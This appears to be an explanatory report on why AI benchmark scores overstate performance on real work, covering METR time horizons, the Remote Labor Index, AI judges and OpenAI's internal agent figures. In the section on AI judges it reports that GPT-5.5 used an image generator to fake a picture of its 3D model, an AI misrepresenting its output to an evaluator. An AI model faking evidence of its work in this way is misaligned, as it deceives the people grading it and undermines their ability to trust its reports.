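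An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model would still have led if it had failed the other 22, with a score of 14.6%.

Better software accounts for part of the rise. The newer models could work on a project for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, although its higher prices offset some of the difference. Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier extension of the time limit, so a longer limit alone was not enough to produce the rise.

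### Why strong models are harder to measure

Most of METR's first time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Planned Obsolescence). The interval was wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks, and few of the unsolved ones were long.

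Kinniment and colleagues report that METR has since added much longer tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, timing three people on one 27-hour task would cost $8,100, and doing the same for 50 such tasks would cost about $400,000, not including the cost of testing models. Tom Adamczewski argued on Epoch AI's podcast that rising costs are acceptable as long as the answers become more valuable too.

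Even when METR can pay, it may not find enough people who can finish the hardest tasks, and it has to estimate the times for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. Human performance is also becoming less useful as an upper reference point, since the best models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

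Models have struggled with some work that has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet METR rated the newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The designs improved, but verbal grades cannot show whether they improved faster or slower than coding did. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

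### The case that scores overstate usefulness

One explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is that benchmarks favour clean tasks with checkable answers. METR's study of maintainers directly supports this, because the same fixes did much better on automatic tests than in review by the people responsible for the code.

The RLI shows that automatic grading can exaggerate how fast AI performance improves, as well as how good it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge scored newer models far too high.

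| | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

From the older models to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose about sixfold according to the AI judge but only 2.5-fold according to human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI does poorly. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly.

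Messier tasks also produce lower scores. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects that involve thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. But this scoring rule is strict, because if each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all of them on only 3% of tasks.

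*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument, using data on AI agents at OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates the length of task that the agents complete 80% of the time and compares it with the length implied by their ECI scores. For the same models, the implied length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and puts the September frontier at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure.

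Much of that 133-fold gap may come from the conversion. METR's measurements for public models reach only 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the task length at 80% is normally several times shorter. The converted estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% is therefore well above METR's benchmark result.

The 80% threshold also makes the internal figures sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand to agents were impossible, for instance because a file was missing, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% overall. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, would lower the internal figures without showing that agents are worse at feasible tasks.

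### The case for missing context and slow adoption

Models may be more capable than they appear at work, either because they lack information that employees have or because organisations have not yet adapted to them. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the RLI give a model one fixed prompt, whereas people normally ask questions and get feedback. They expect models that score highly on these tests to change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

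METR's first trial fits this account. The AI tools lacked the developers' knowledge of their projects' unwritten standards, so developers could lose the time they saved in writing code to correcting it. The RLI's critic agent is further evidence that a model's setup affects how useful its work is.

Adoption can also lag because, as Hong and colleagues point out, somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes when a model meets 65% of the requirements. A rise from 40% to 65% may save little labour, while a rise from 90% to 100% may let an employer hand over the whole task. Steady progress in capability could therefore have little economic effect for a long time, followed by a rapid one.

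But missing context does not explain all the failures. Epoch AI gave models about as much context as a new employee would get, and GPT-6 Astra had all the information it needed to detect its own faulty token limit. Slow adoption probably does not explain failures at OpenAI either, because its staff use agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

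### Whether the gap is closing

The same OpenAI figure was 23% in March, so performance on real work is rising too. The table shows two such rises in log-odds, each divided by the growth expected in the ECI over the same period at 14 points a year.

| | Period | Change | Rise in log-odds | Rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | about 8 months | 2.5% to 15.8% | 1.99 | 0.21 |
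| OpenAI research tasks | 7 months | 23% to 46% | 1.05 | 0.13 |

These rates are similar to those of ordinary benchmarks such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. AI performance on real work may therefore be improving about as fast as benchmark scores while remaining well below them. Both rates are rough, because changes in software and budgets inflated the RLI's rise, and OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

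METR's study of maintainers gives weak evidence that progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks. The share of fixes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

A gap in percentage points can also widen while the delay between benchmarks and real work stays the same. Suppose the log-odds of success on real work are always two units below those on a benchmark, and both rise by two units a year, so the delay is always one year.

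| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Real work | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Gap | 10 points | 38 | 38 | 10 |

Performance on real work stays one year behind benchmark performance throughout, although an observer in year 1 would see the gap in scores almost quadruple. To tell a fixed delay from a growing one, researchers need to give successive models the same real tasks, with the same software, budgets and human graders. The RLI comes closest to this, but its software and budgets have changed.
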